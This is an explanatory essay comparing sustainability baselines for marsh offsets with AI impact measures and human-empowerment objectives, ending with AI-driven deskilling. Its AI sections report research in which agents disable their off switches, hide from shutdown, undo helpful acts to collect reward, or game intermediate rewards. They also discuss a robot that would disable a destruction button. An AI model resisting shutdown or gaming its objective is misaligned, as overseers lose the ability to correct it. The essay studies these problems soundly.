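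Some policies go further and include development itself in the forecast. Maron and colleagues call this nonsensical, because a government can then meet the goal by doing nothing. It could claim a net gain for clearing 99 hectares of forest if it would otherwise have cleared 100. A promise to stop net losses by some future date is vague, since nobody knows how much will be left then. If the region promised today to stop its losses in 20 years, it would be promising to keep about 668 hectares, or fewer if landowners hurried to drain their land first.

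### How an exaggerated decline makes a loss look like a gain

Credit for preventing a loss depends on a forecast of what would have happened without protection, which nobody can check at the site once it is protected. In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015) calculated the rates of decline that Australian offset policies assumed. The steepest was 4.2 per cent a year, and the average was more than five times the recent rate of woody vegetation loss. Part of the assumed decline might have been in the vegetation's quality rather than its area, but where a policy allowed them to separate the two, they did not find the rapid fall in quality needed to explain the difference.

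The table applies errors of this size to the port. In each row the developer protects just enough marsh to report no net loss.

| Real decline per year | Assumed decline per year | Marsh protected | Marsh left after 20 years | Marsh left if nobody had built the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 201 hectares | 668 hectares | 668 hectares |
| 2% | 4.2% | 74 hectares | 625 hectares | 668 hectares |
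| 0.4% | 2% | 201 hectares | 846 hectares | 923 hectares |

A forecast of steep decline lowers the value of the marsh under the port, since most of it was expected to disappear anyway, and raises the credit for every hectare the developer protects. In the bottom row, the forecast is five times too steep, and the region loses 77 hectares that don't appear in the accounts. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (2025) warns that "whatever is assumed will become the reality". South Australia's scheme, which it describes, is meant to prevent this by requiring gains 10 per cent larger than the damage. In the bottom row, that requirement would add less than 2 hectares, too little to make up for the error in the forecast.

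Developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate, because a steeper forecast makes their offsets cheaper. Maseyk, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Improving averted loss estimates for better biodiversity outcomes from offset exchanges*, add that conservationists may exaggerate too, because people who dread losing a place tend to overestimate the risk. They calculate the gain from protecting a site as

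$$G = (P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}) \times A$$

where $A$ is the site's area and the two probabilities are the chances of losing it without and with protection.

An accurate forecast can still be the wrong one to use. In an example from Maron and colleagues, a mining company wants to destroy 500 rare plants. It offers to protect 700 others on land that it says it would otherwise be 80 per cent likely to mine, and claims a gain of 0.8 × 700, or 560 plants. But the law would have required the company to offset any loss from that second mine as well, so the true gain is zero. Buying a neighbouring property and removing the livestock would be better, because the law doesn't require anybody to offset grazing.

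Maseyk and colleagues recommend basing forecasts on recent losses at similar sites. An accounting tool for New Zealand's Department of Conservation uses a static baseline instead of a forecast, so developers get no credit for preventing losses. This removes the opportunity to exaggerate expected losses, but it also denies credit to a developer who saves a marsh from a real threat.

The same problem affects policies that promise more than no net loss. *Achieving 'nature positive' requires net gain legislation* (Thomas, Chung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an endangered population of 100 animals that scientists expect to fall to 80. If it falls only to 90, a government can report a "relative net gain", even though the population has lost ten animals. An "absolute net gain" would require more than 100. The international "nature positive" goal originally meant an increase from the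 state of nature in 2020, but Thomas and colleagues found that the Australian government's draft law referred only to "a baseline", without naming a year.

### When nature is recovering

Measuring loss from the present state can be less strict than measuring it from the projected trend. If a 1,000-hectare marsh were growing by 2 per cent a year, it would cover about 1,486 hectares after 20 years. A government that promised only to keep the original 1,000 hectares could let developers destroy the other 486 without any offsets.

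Bull and colleagues found this reversal in a mathematical model of offsets. Where nature was declining, development with offsets counted as a net loss compared with the starting state, but a net gain compared with a future without development. Where nature was recovering, the results were reversed. Every offset scheme looked like a success when compared with development that had no offsets.

Bull and colleagues also simulated urban growth on the native grasslands west of Melbourne, where weeds and other pressures would degrade the grassland even without development. Compared with the starting state, development with offsets produced a net loss. It became better than no development only after about 30 years, because the offset sites took time to improve. But when they counted only the developed sites and the offset sites, leaving out the grassland deteriorating elsewhere, the scheme showed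 a net gain from about year 20. Anyone measuring a loss therefore has to choose an area as well as a date.

### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that researchers tend to judge a fish stock by its size at the start of their careers. By the time the next generation begins work, the stock has shrunk, and they take the smaller size as normal. He called this "shifting baseline syndrome".

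If the region's marsh keeps shrinking by 2 per cent a year, a woman who grows up with 1,000 hectares will see about 603 left after 25 years. Her daughter will see those 603 hectares fall to 364, and her granddaughter will see 364 fall to 220. Each of them lives through a loss of 40 per cent, but over the three generations the marsh shrinks by 78 per cent. If each generation promises to keep what it inherited as an adult, all three can keep their promises while the marsh shrinks during every childhood. A rule against decline therefore needs to measure loss from a fixed date, because "the present" is a later date for each generation.

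Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages see environmental change. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 results that pointed clearly one way. Some studies found almost no difference, but among Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80 per cent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

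This is fairly good evidence that the effect is common, at least among the fishers and farmers who were the subjects of most of the research. Soga and Gaston caution that the studies had a moderate risk of bias, and that fisheries researchers may not have published results that showed no effect. A difference between the young and the old also doesn't show who is right, since older people may idealise their youth.

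*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) compared measurements of the environment with the beliefs of 1,018 people surveyed in a new district of Harbin, China. The number of fish species in the local river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020 after the water became cleaner and people restocked the river. The river therefore had 30 more species in 2020 than in 2000, but 15 fewer than in the 1970s, so residents can miss an improvement as well as a decline. Gao and colleagues think that people who don't notice a recovery may be less likely to ask for more of it. In most cases, spending time in nature did not by itself make people's beliefs more accurate.

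Written records can preserve a baseline for longer than memory, but they have a similar weakness. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares centuries of written reports of extreme weather with natural records of the same climate. The differences suggest that writers judged a drought or flood partly by comparison with recent ones. They also tended to record unusual conditions and leave out the normal ones that later readers need for a baseline.

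### Reference conditions in ecosystem accounts

The United Nations adopted rules for ecosystem accounting in 2021 that compare an ecosystem's quality with a reference condition. Accountants measure several features and convert each one to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{V - L}{H - L}$$

Here $V$ is the measured value, $H$ is the value in the reference condition, and $L$ is the value in a collapsed ecosystem. Suppose each survey plot has 40 native plant species in an undisturbed marsh, 24 in the region's marsh, and none in a collapsed marsh. The region's plant score is 24 divided by 40, or 0.6.

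For natural ecosystems, the rules favour a reference condition in which natural processes dominate and the ecosystem can sustain itself. Accountants estimate this condition from undisturbed places where any survive, and otherwise from historical records, models or expert judgement. A wheat field has no natural condition, so they need another reference, such as a well-managed field whose soil stays fertile.

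A degraded reference makes an ecosystem look healthier. Suppose a region's marshes have 24 species per plot. If accountants use the best surviving marsh, with 30 species per plot, as the reference, the region's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 although its marshes have not changed. However, the direction of change does not depend on the reference. If the number of species falls from 24 to 18, the score falls under either choice.

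The accounts also record the score at the start and end of each period, so they measure condition against the reference condition and recent change against the start of the period. Area and condition together are more informative than area alone. The Australian state of Victoria multiplies the two to get "habitat hectares", and on that measure the region's 1,000 hectares count as 600. If pollution lowered the score to 0.4, they would count as 400, even if farmers stopped draining the marsh.

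A government can record that a marsh scores 0.6 against its reference condition and decide that this is good enough, so a reference condition need not be a target. European Union law does set a target for protected species and habitats, called "favourable conservation status". But Maron and colleagues found that in practice authorities mostly keep habitats in their current state, and mainly when somebody proposes a development.

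### Should people leave the world as they found it?

In his 1991 lecture, Solow criticised a UNESCO statement that each generation should hand on air, water and soil as pure as it received them, along with every species of animal. He called this infeasible, because people who followed it literally could not build roads, dams or piers. He also doubted that later generations would want it, since he did not think he would be better off if he had found the world exactly as the Iroquois left it.

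This argument is strong against using the present or past state of everything as a baseline, because nobody can put burnt coal back in the ground and few people would give up every hospital to restore the land beneath it. The argument is much weaker against a rule that protects one stock, because the region could keep 1,000 hectares of marsh and still build hospitals. Solow knew that he was better off with modern America than without it, but the Iroquois lost most of their land as it developed, and their descendants may judge the exchange differently.

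Like UNESCO, Solow used the present as his baseline, but he applied it to a total rather than to each part, as accountants do when they ask whether wealth per head has declined.

### Regions that drained their marsh first

A rule that forbids decline from present levels favours whoever used up a stock before the rule began. Suppose a neighbouring region also started with 2,000 hectares of marsh but never drained any. Under this rule, the first region must keep its remaining 1,000 hectares and may keep earning money from its farms. The neighbour must keep all 2,000 and may not drain any for farms, although it has done less damage.

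Climate policy has faced this complaint. Bull and colleagues point out that the Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels, which gave countries with high emissions that year a high starting point. They mention a proposed adjustment that would let poorer countries emit more as they develop and require larger cuts from industrial countries.

Rules about total wealth have the same defect. After Nauru's trust funds had lost most of their money, a rule against declining wealth would have required the next generation to preserve only what was left.

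Measuring from a past state would treat the two regions alike, since both would need 2,000 hectares. But the people who drained the marsh are dead, and their poorest descendants might have to give up farms they depend on. Somebody also has to choose the date. Bull and colleagues note that three quarters of the Aral Sea has turned from salt lake to scrubland in recent decades, so restoring the sea of 1960 would require a very different plan from restoring the sea of 2000.

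It seems better to decide how much people should keep separately from who should pay for it. The two regions could agree that they need 2,600 hectares between them, and the first could use some of its farm income to pay the neighbour for keeping more than its share. They would then divide the cost according to what happened in the past, but neither would have to recreate past conditions.

### Protecting functions instead of states

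The standard of 800 hectares comes from asking what the marsh must do. Suppose that 250 of its hectares lie beside the river and can each hold 3 units of floodwater, while the other 750 lie higher up and can each hold 1. Together they hold 1,500 units, and the towns downstream need 1,200. If both kinds of marsh shrink in proportion, the region needs 800 hectares. But it has other ways to reach 1,200:

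| Riverside marsh | Upper marsh | Total area | Floodwater held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hectares | 750 hectares | 1,000 hectares | 1,500 units |
| 200 hectares | 600 hectares | 800 hectares | 1,200 units |
| 250 hectares | 450 hectares | 700 hectares | 1,200 units |
| 300 hectares | 300 hectares | 600 hectares | 1,200 units |

A rule that protects the marsh's function allows all four rows and many more, whereas a rule that preserved its state would allow only the top row. People in the region can therefore change their minds about where to farm, build or restore, and they can change even more if they find another way to hold back floods. The standard still forbids some losses that a projected baseline would permit. If both kinds of marsh declined by 2 per cent a year, the region would fall below 1,200 units after about 11 years, even if that decline matched the forecast exactly.

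Several governments already write functions into their policies. According to the review by Maron and colleagues, the United States aims for no overall loss of the "functions and values" of its wetlands, and Canada aims to maintain or improve the productivity of its fisheries. But these policies generally still use the current level as their baseline. Under such a policy, the region would have to keep 1,500 units of flood storage because it has 1,500 today, although the towns need only 1,200. To keep the target from depending on the starting date, a government has to base it on a need, as Ekins and colleagues do when they measure the sustainability gap.

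Each added function reduces this freedom. If a colony of birds needs 650 hectares of upper marsh and young fish need all 250 riverside hectares, the region can drain only 100 hectares. If ecologists added a requirement for every plant and insect, they would protect almost the whole marsh as it is. The list also leaves out functions that nobody has discovered, so the region still needs a margin of safety.

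Places that people refuse to trade need separate protection. If the region's founders are buried beside one pool in the marsh, the region can keep that pool as it is and still leave most of the marsh open to change.

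## How do proposed AI measures of human options handle gains and losses?

The marsh's engineers could set a standard because they knew what the marsh had to do, but people who give an AI system a task can rarely list everything it should leave alone. Suppose engineers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A robot that maximises this reward will break the vase. An impact measure is a penalty meant to prevent this without a list of fragile objects. It reduces the robot's reward by an amount that depends on which outcomes its actions have put out of reach.

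### Penalising only losses

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) moves between squares. A state is a complete description of such a world at one moment. The reachability $R(x; y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 if the agent can never get from $x$ to $y$. Otherwise, it falls as the number of steps needed increases. With a discount of 1 per cent per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

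Some earlier methods penalised an agent for making it impossible to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act then brought the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the losses over all states instead:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state and $|S|$ is the number of states. This measure, called relative reachability, counts the change as zero if a state has become easier to reach. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

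They tried several baselines, including ones roughly equivalent to the marsh's present state and its projected path. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it could not be undone. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, most versions of the penalty led it to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems. But this baseline excuses some damage, as does a forecast that farmers would have drained the marsh anyway. If a self-driving car would crash whenever its controller did nothing, the controller is not penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too.

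### Penalising change in either direction

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, built on this work but replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it is not trying to achieve. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward the agent could still earn on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent's reward $R$ becomes

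$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The vertical bars make a gain count as much as a loss. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an agent can gain abilities by avoiding shutdown. If engineers are about to switch off a factory robot and it hides, it can achieve more than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the never-acted baseline, the agent disabled its off switch under the losses-only penalties but not under those that counted both gains and losses. They added that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making desirable changes.

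Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random and found that as few as five could make an agent careful. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then used a single random goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do tasks that people might set later. This gives the agent no incentive to interfere with things like the customer's sushi, though the result did not yet cover worlds with chance events. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to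 Avoid Negative Side Effects*, called the early results promising but concluded that important problems remained.

Both penalties measure what the agent could still do. They protect people's options only to the extent that the two overlap.

### A dam, a poisoned river and a new lake

Suppose an AI system manages the valley whose heirs might want to fish for salmon, go boating or water-ski. At present, anyone who wants to do one of these has an even chance of being able to, so each option is attainable to degree 0.5. A dam would make fishing impossible and the other two certain, changing the degrees to 0, 1 and 1. The table also shows two other projects. Poison would kill the salmon and improve nothing, and a new lake would make boating and water-skiing certain without harming the salmon. The penalties are totals rather than averages to keep the arithmetic simple.

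| Rule | Dam (0, 1, 1) | Poison (0, 0.5, 0.5) | New lake (0.5, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three | Rises from 1.5 to 2 | Falls from 1.5 to 1 | Rises from 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Losses only | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 0.5 | No penalty |
| Change in either direction | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
| Floor of 0.25 for each option | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

None of these researchers compares the measures with weak and strong sustainability, so the comparison here is an inference. The sum works like weak sustainability, since better boating makes up for the lost salmon. The floor works like a rule for critical natural capital. The losses-only penalty is closest to the sustainability gap of Ekins and colleagues, in which a surplus in one place can't cancel a shortage in another. But the penalty adds up losses across options, so ending the fishing counts the same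 as making five options slightly harder to attain.

The either-direction penalty has no close match in weak or strong sustainability. It resembles the UNESCO statement that Solow criticised, under which each generation should pass on the world as it received it. It also ranks the projects strangely, since the poison's penalty is a third of the dam's and half of the lake's.

### How much reward buys the dam?

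The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward, so a large enough reward outweighs it. Under relative reachability, the penalty is $\beta$ times the average loss, which for the dam is 0.5 divided by 3, or about 0.17. If $\beta$ is 3, the penalty is 0.5, and the system will build the dam for any reward above 0.5. If $\beta$ is 30, the reward has to exceed 5. Only the floor forbids the dam regardless of the reward. Once the reward is counted, even the losses-only penalty allows the kind of exchange that weak sustainability allows.

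Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty that large enough benefits could outweigh to a strict constraint. An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state could never make an omelette, however much people wanted one, because it could not break the eggs. They wanted the penalty to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking into a vase, but not the value of an omelette. They accepted that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid.

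Setting the exchange rate is difficult. For each gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. Nobody has such a score for a real valley. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could lower $\lambda$ until the agent becomes useful, which errs on the side of caution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the system is running, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a limit suits harms that recur, such as broken vases, better than harms that can happen only once, such as salmon dying out.

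Penalties have had a similar partial effect on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents received requests for favours, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the rate of harm in these risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also lowered the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

### One figure for everybody's power

Other researchers measure people's options directly. Many of them use "empowerment", a measure of how strongly someone's actions determine what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program, so that the programmer keeps the important decisions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) treats a fall in a bystander's empowerment as harm. But empowerment is a total, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that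 it can stay the same when an agent removes one reachable state and adds another. A penalty on lost empowerment might therefore miss the loss of a dish of sushi if the agent put a vase in its place.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine many people's options into a single figure for a robot to increase. The robot does not try to find out what anyone actually wants. For each person $h$ and each goal $g$ she might have, it estimates the chance $V_h(g)$ that she would achieve the goal, allowing for her mistakes and limited knowledge. Her effective number of options is

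$$X_h = \sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

so somebody who can choose between eight certain outcomes has an $X_h$ of 8. Her power is the logarithm of this to base 2, in this case three bits, or three yes-or-no choices. The score for everyone at one moment is

$$U = -\left(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\right)^{\eta}$$

which gets closer to zero as people gain options. The robot adds up the expected scores for all future steps, multiplying each step's score by a further factor of $\gamma$.

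| Parameter | Value in their experiment | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| $\zeta$ | 2 | Favours options that a person can count on |
| $\xi$ | 1 | Protects the least powerful people more |
| $\eta$ | 1.1 | Favours an even level of power over time |
| $\gamma$ | 0.99 | Gives later steps more weight |

With $\zeta$ at 2, the dam raises an heir's effective number of options from 0.75 to 2. The number would have risen even if boating and water-skiing had improved only to 0.75 each, leaving the plain sum at 1.5. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, adopt the axiom that shifting attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase a person's power. Their reason is sensible, since two certain outcomes give a person more control than two coin tosses. But the axiom reverses the relative-price effect, under which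 nature gains value as it becomes scarce. The measure gives an option less weight as it becomes less attainable, so within one person's life it is more permissive than weak sustainability.

**Between persons.** Suppose two people have two options each. With $\xi$ at 1, the sum inside the brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses an option, her term alone is 1, so the sum stays above 1 however many options the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham chose this value to stop the robot from taking away anyone's "last binary choice". For two people, the formula behaves like the constant-elasticity formula for capital and minerals with an elasticity of 0.5, at which no amount of capital could make up for a large enough loss of the mineral.

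The protection weakens as the number of other people grows. If three people have two options each and one of them drops to a single option, the score still improves if the other two go from two options to five. The 2026 paper proves that gains to $k$ other people, who also start with two options each, can never make up for such a loss if $k$ is at most $2^{\xi} - 1$. Protecting one person against eight billion others therefore requires a $\xi$ of about 33, and the robot would then attend almost only to the least powerful people. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

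**Between periods.** The factor $\gamma$ makes later losses count for less. For a world with one person, yearly steps and the values in the table, having 1,000 options a year for 76 years and only one ever after scores slightly better than having two options forever. Raising $\eta$ to 5 lengthens the period needed from 76 years to 345, but as long as $\gamma$ is below 1, a long enough period of plenty can outweigh permanent powerlessness afterwards. National wealth accounts have the same weakness.

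The 2026 paper also mentions using the total differently, by forbidding the robot from letting it fall. This would be close to a rule against declining wealth per head. It would stop the robot from reducing people's power overall but would still let it exchange one option for another. The researchers warn that the rule may also be impossible to satisfy.

Such exchanges could include people's control over the robot itself. Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. On this measure, hospitals that can't run without their AI system have gained more than they lost. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether disabling the button is undesirable, since the robot would do it only when total human power rises. This reasoning holds only if the total gives the right weight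 to people's lost option of destroying the robot.

In one experiment, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person whose goal it didn't know. It succeeded in all five training runs. But the simulation included only one person, so it could not test the trade-offs between people.

### Attributes missing from the objective

Heitzig and Potham have their robot favour actions that give a higher total without always choosing the highest, partly because their measure will "almost certainly miss" some important aspects of power. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved how harmful such omissions can be in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

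In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so reducing any attribute makes room to increase another. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective as far as it can.

If the robot's changes eventually settle, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still lower a missing attribute and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, so its changes would not have settled.

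The person may still be better off at that point, so the main theorem adds two conditions. States of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The robot then eventually leaves her below any level of wellbeing she chooses, however it optimises and whichever attributes are left out.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they reward the system only for the first two. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. The table adds invented starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

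| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | What the system maximises | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For a while the incomplete objective works well, so early success tells the designers little about how the optimisation will end.

An attribute missing from an AI's measure resembles an asset missing from a wealth account, though this comparison is also an inference. The World Bank's accounts exclude the atmosphere, so a country that burned coal to build factories could record a gain while the climate deteriorated. The omission does limited damage as long as governments use the accounts mainly as information, but a powerful system that maximised measured wealth would have a reason to convert everything the accounts exclude into something they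 include.

The theorem depends on the assumption that lowering one attribute always allows another to increase. This is often false in nature. For example, a system rewarded for keeping children healthy would have some reason to spare the forest that protects their drinking water, even if its stated goal did not include the forest. The theorem therefore applies best to things that compete with the stated goal and contribute nothing to it.

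Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold constant every attribute the objective doesn't mention, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In sustainability terms, this allows substitution among the attributes the objective mentions but no substitution for the others. They admit that holding a large set of unidentified attributes constant is hard, which is the problem impact measures are meant to solve. The second remedy is for people to keep revising the objective, which works in their model if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

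An objective can also go wrong by including too much. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a twentieth of the final reward for reaching an intermediate step, and its best policy is to stay there and never finish. Options are also means, so an AI system rewarded for keeping them open might have a reason to stop people from using them up. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, since the person keeps her choice in the meantime. The robot would eventually obey, because something she could never do would not count as an option.

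Turner and colleagues' random goals protected things that none of the goals mentioned, which is some evidence that a list need not be complete. But random goals give the least protection to things connected to little else. If the beetle in the town's hollow died out, hardly any other goal would become harder to achieve, so a penalty based on a few random goals would probably not save it.

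## What happens when these rules are applied to a superintelligent AI?

A human skill can be as easy to overlook as the beetle, because losing it doesn't harm anyone's other goals while an AI system does the same work. Suppose a superintelligent AI, which far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, offers to take over medical diagnosis in a country where 100,000 patients a year have serious illnesses that are hard to identify. Doctors correctly diagnose 80,000 of these patients, and the AI would correctly diagnose 95,000. But the doctors' ability would decline without practice, and after twenty years they could correctly diagnose only 50,000 without the AI. The AI also offers to draft the country's laws, and members of parliament would lose their ability to do so in the same way.

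These figures are invented. Researchers have looked for real losses of this kind, though only with much weaker systems.

### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, which they used only on certain days. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per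 cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than running a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and examine almost twice as many people. The falls were also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, and those rates may have been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

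*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than adenoma detection.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
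|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost vigilance more than skill. The Norwegian evidence on beginners is limited because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

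Other studies tested how people perform once help ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI improved their results on tasks such as mathematics and reading while they had it, but without it they did worse and gave up more often. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. Those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the others 67 per cent. The article also describes accountants who had relied on automated software without AI for more than a decade and, when they no longer had it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

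The accountants are the closest parallel to the twenty years in the example. According to an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, there is little evidence so far of widespread deskilling among professionals. But none of these studies followed a generation that trained with AI from the start. Such trainees might never acquire the skill, a danger that Adam Rodman, a doctor quoted in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025), calls "never-skilling".

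### Should the country accept the offer?

Nobody seems to have published an assessment of such an offer under the rules of sustainability, so applying them here is an inference. Under weak sustainability, the country may give up its doctors' skill for something of equal value. It gains 15,000 correct diagnoses each year the AI works and loses 30,000 each year it doesn't. The country therefore gains on average if the AI works more than two years in three, and a superintelligent AI would presumably do much better than that. But this calculation only covers failures that last a year. If people had to stop trusting the AI permanently, they would lose 30,000 diagnoses a year until they had trained new doctors, with few people left to teach them.

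The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations on days with AI. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than without AI in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived, although this drop was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues think that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials may already have come to rely on it.

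If the country instead adds everything people can do into one total, the answer depends on whether that includes what they can do with the AI. With it, they can identify 95,000 patients, up from 80,000, but without it they can identify only 50,000. A national wealth account would raise a further problem, because the World Bank values human capital by workers' expected earnings. Once the AI diagnoses patients more cheaply than doctors can, diagnostic skill earns almost nothing, so losing it would barely lower the total, even though the skill would by then be the only backup.

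A floor would avoid this. The country could accept the AI on condition that its doctors can always identify, say, 65,000 of the patients by themselves. But diagnosis is hardly a critical capacity by the three tests of Ekins and colleagues, because the AI can do it and people could relearn it as long as somebody could still teach them. The floor is insurance, and how high it should be depends on how likely the AI is to fail and how long people would need to recover.

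A country that refuses the offer while it waits for more information will not learn how fast skills would decline, because they decline only if people use the AI. It would do better to try the AI in one region and then withdraw it for a while, much as in the Norwegian trial. But a trial of a few years could not show what would happen after the last doctors trained without AI had retired.

Drafting law is harder to judge under any of these rules. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, but nobody has a similar test for a good statute. People find out whether a law is good partly by arguing about it. If members of parliament could no longer follow the drafts, the country would lose some of its ability to judge whether the drafts had improved.

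### Which human capacities might be critical?

Owe and Baum think that anyone who wants to sustain something should specify why it is valuable, how long people should be able to sustain it, and how much effort it deserves. Of the 82 publications on AI and sustainability they examined, 74 gave no time scale and none specified how much effort to make.

How long a country would want to keep its doctors' skill depends on why people value it. If the skill matters only as a means to health, the country needs it only until it has some other protection against the AI failing. But some people may value human understanding of disease for its own sake. They would want to keep it indefinitely and would not accept any number of correct diagnoses by a machine as a substitute.

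The table applies the three tests for critical natural capital to four human capacities. The answers are judgements and not research findings.

| Capacity | Can anything else do it? | Is the loss reversible? | Could the loss be disastrous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving without the AI | No, by definition | Yes, over years, if the AI keeps working meanwhile | Yes |
| Knowledge and skill | Largely, while the AI works | Yes, while somebody can still teach | Yes, if the AI fails |
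| Dissent | No, since nobody can disagree on another person's behalf | Perhaps, but people may stop wanting it | Yes |
| Correcting or withdrawing the AI | Partly, through other AI systems | Perhaps not, if the AI resists | Yes |

These capacities support one another. A country whose food supply would collapse without the AI could not safely withdraw it, even if it had installed many off switches. People also need enough knowledge to notice the AI's mistakes before they can correct it. Medical textbooks alone would be a poor way to keep that knowledge, because somebody would first have to want to become a doctor and then learn without a teacher. Zwarthoed doubted for the same reason whether stored seeds preserve the option of a forest.

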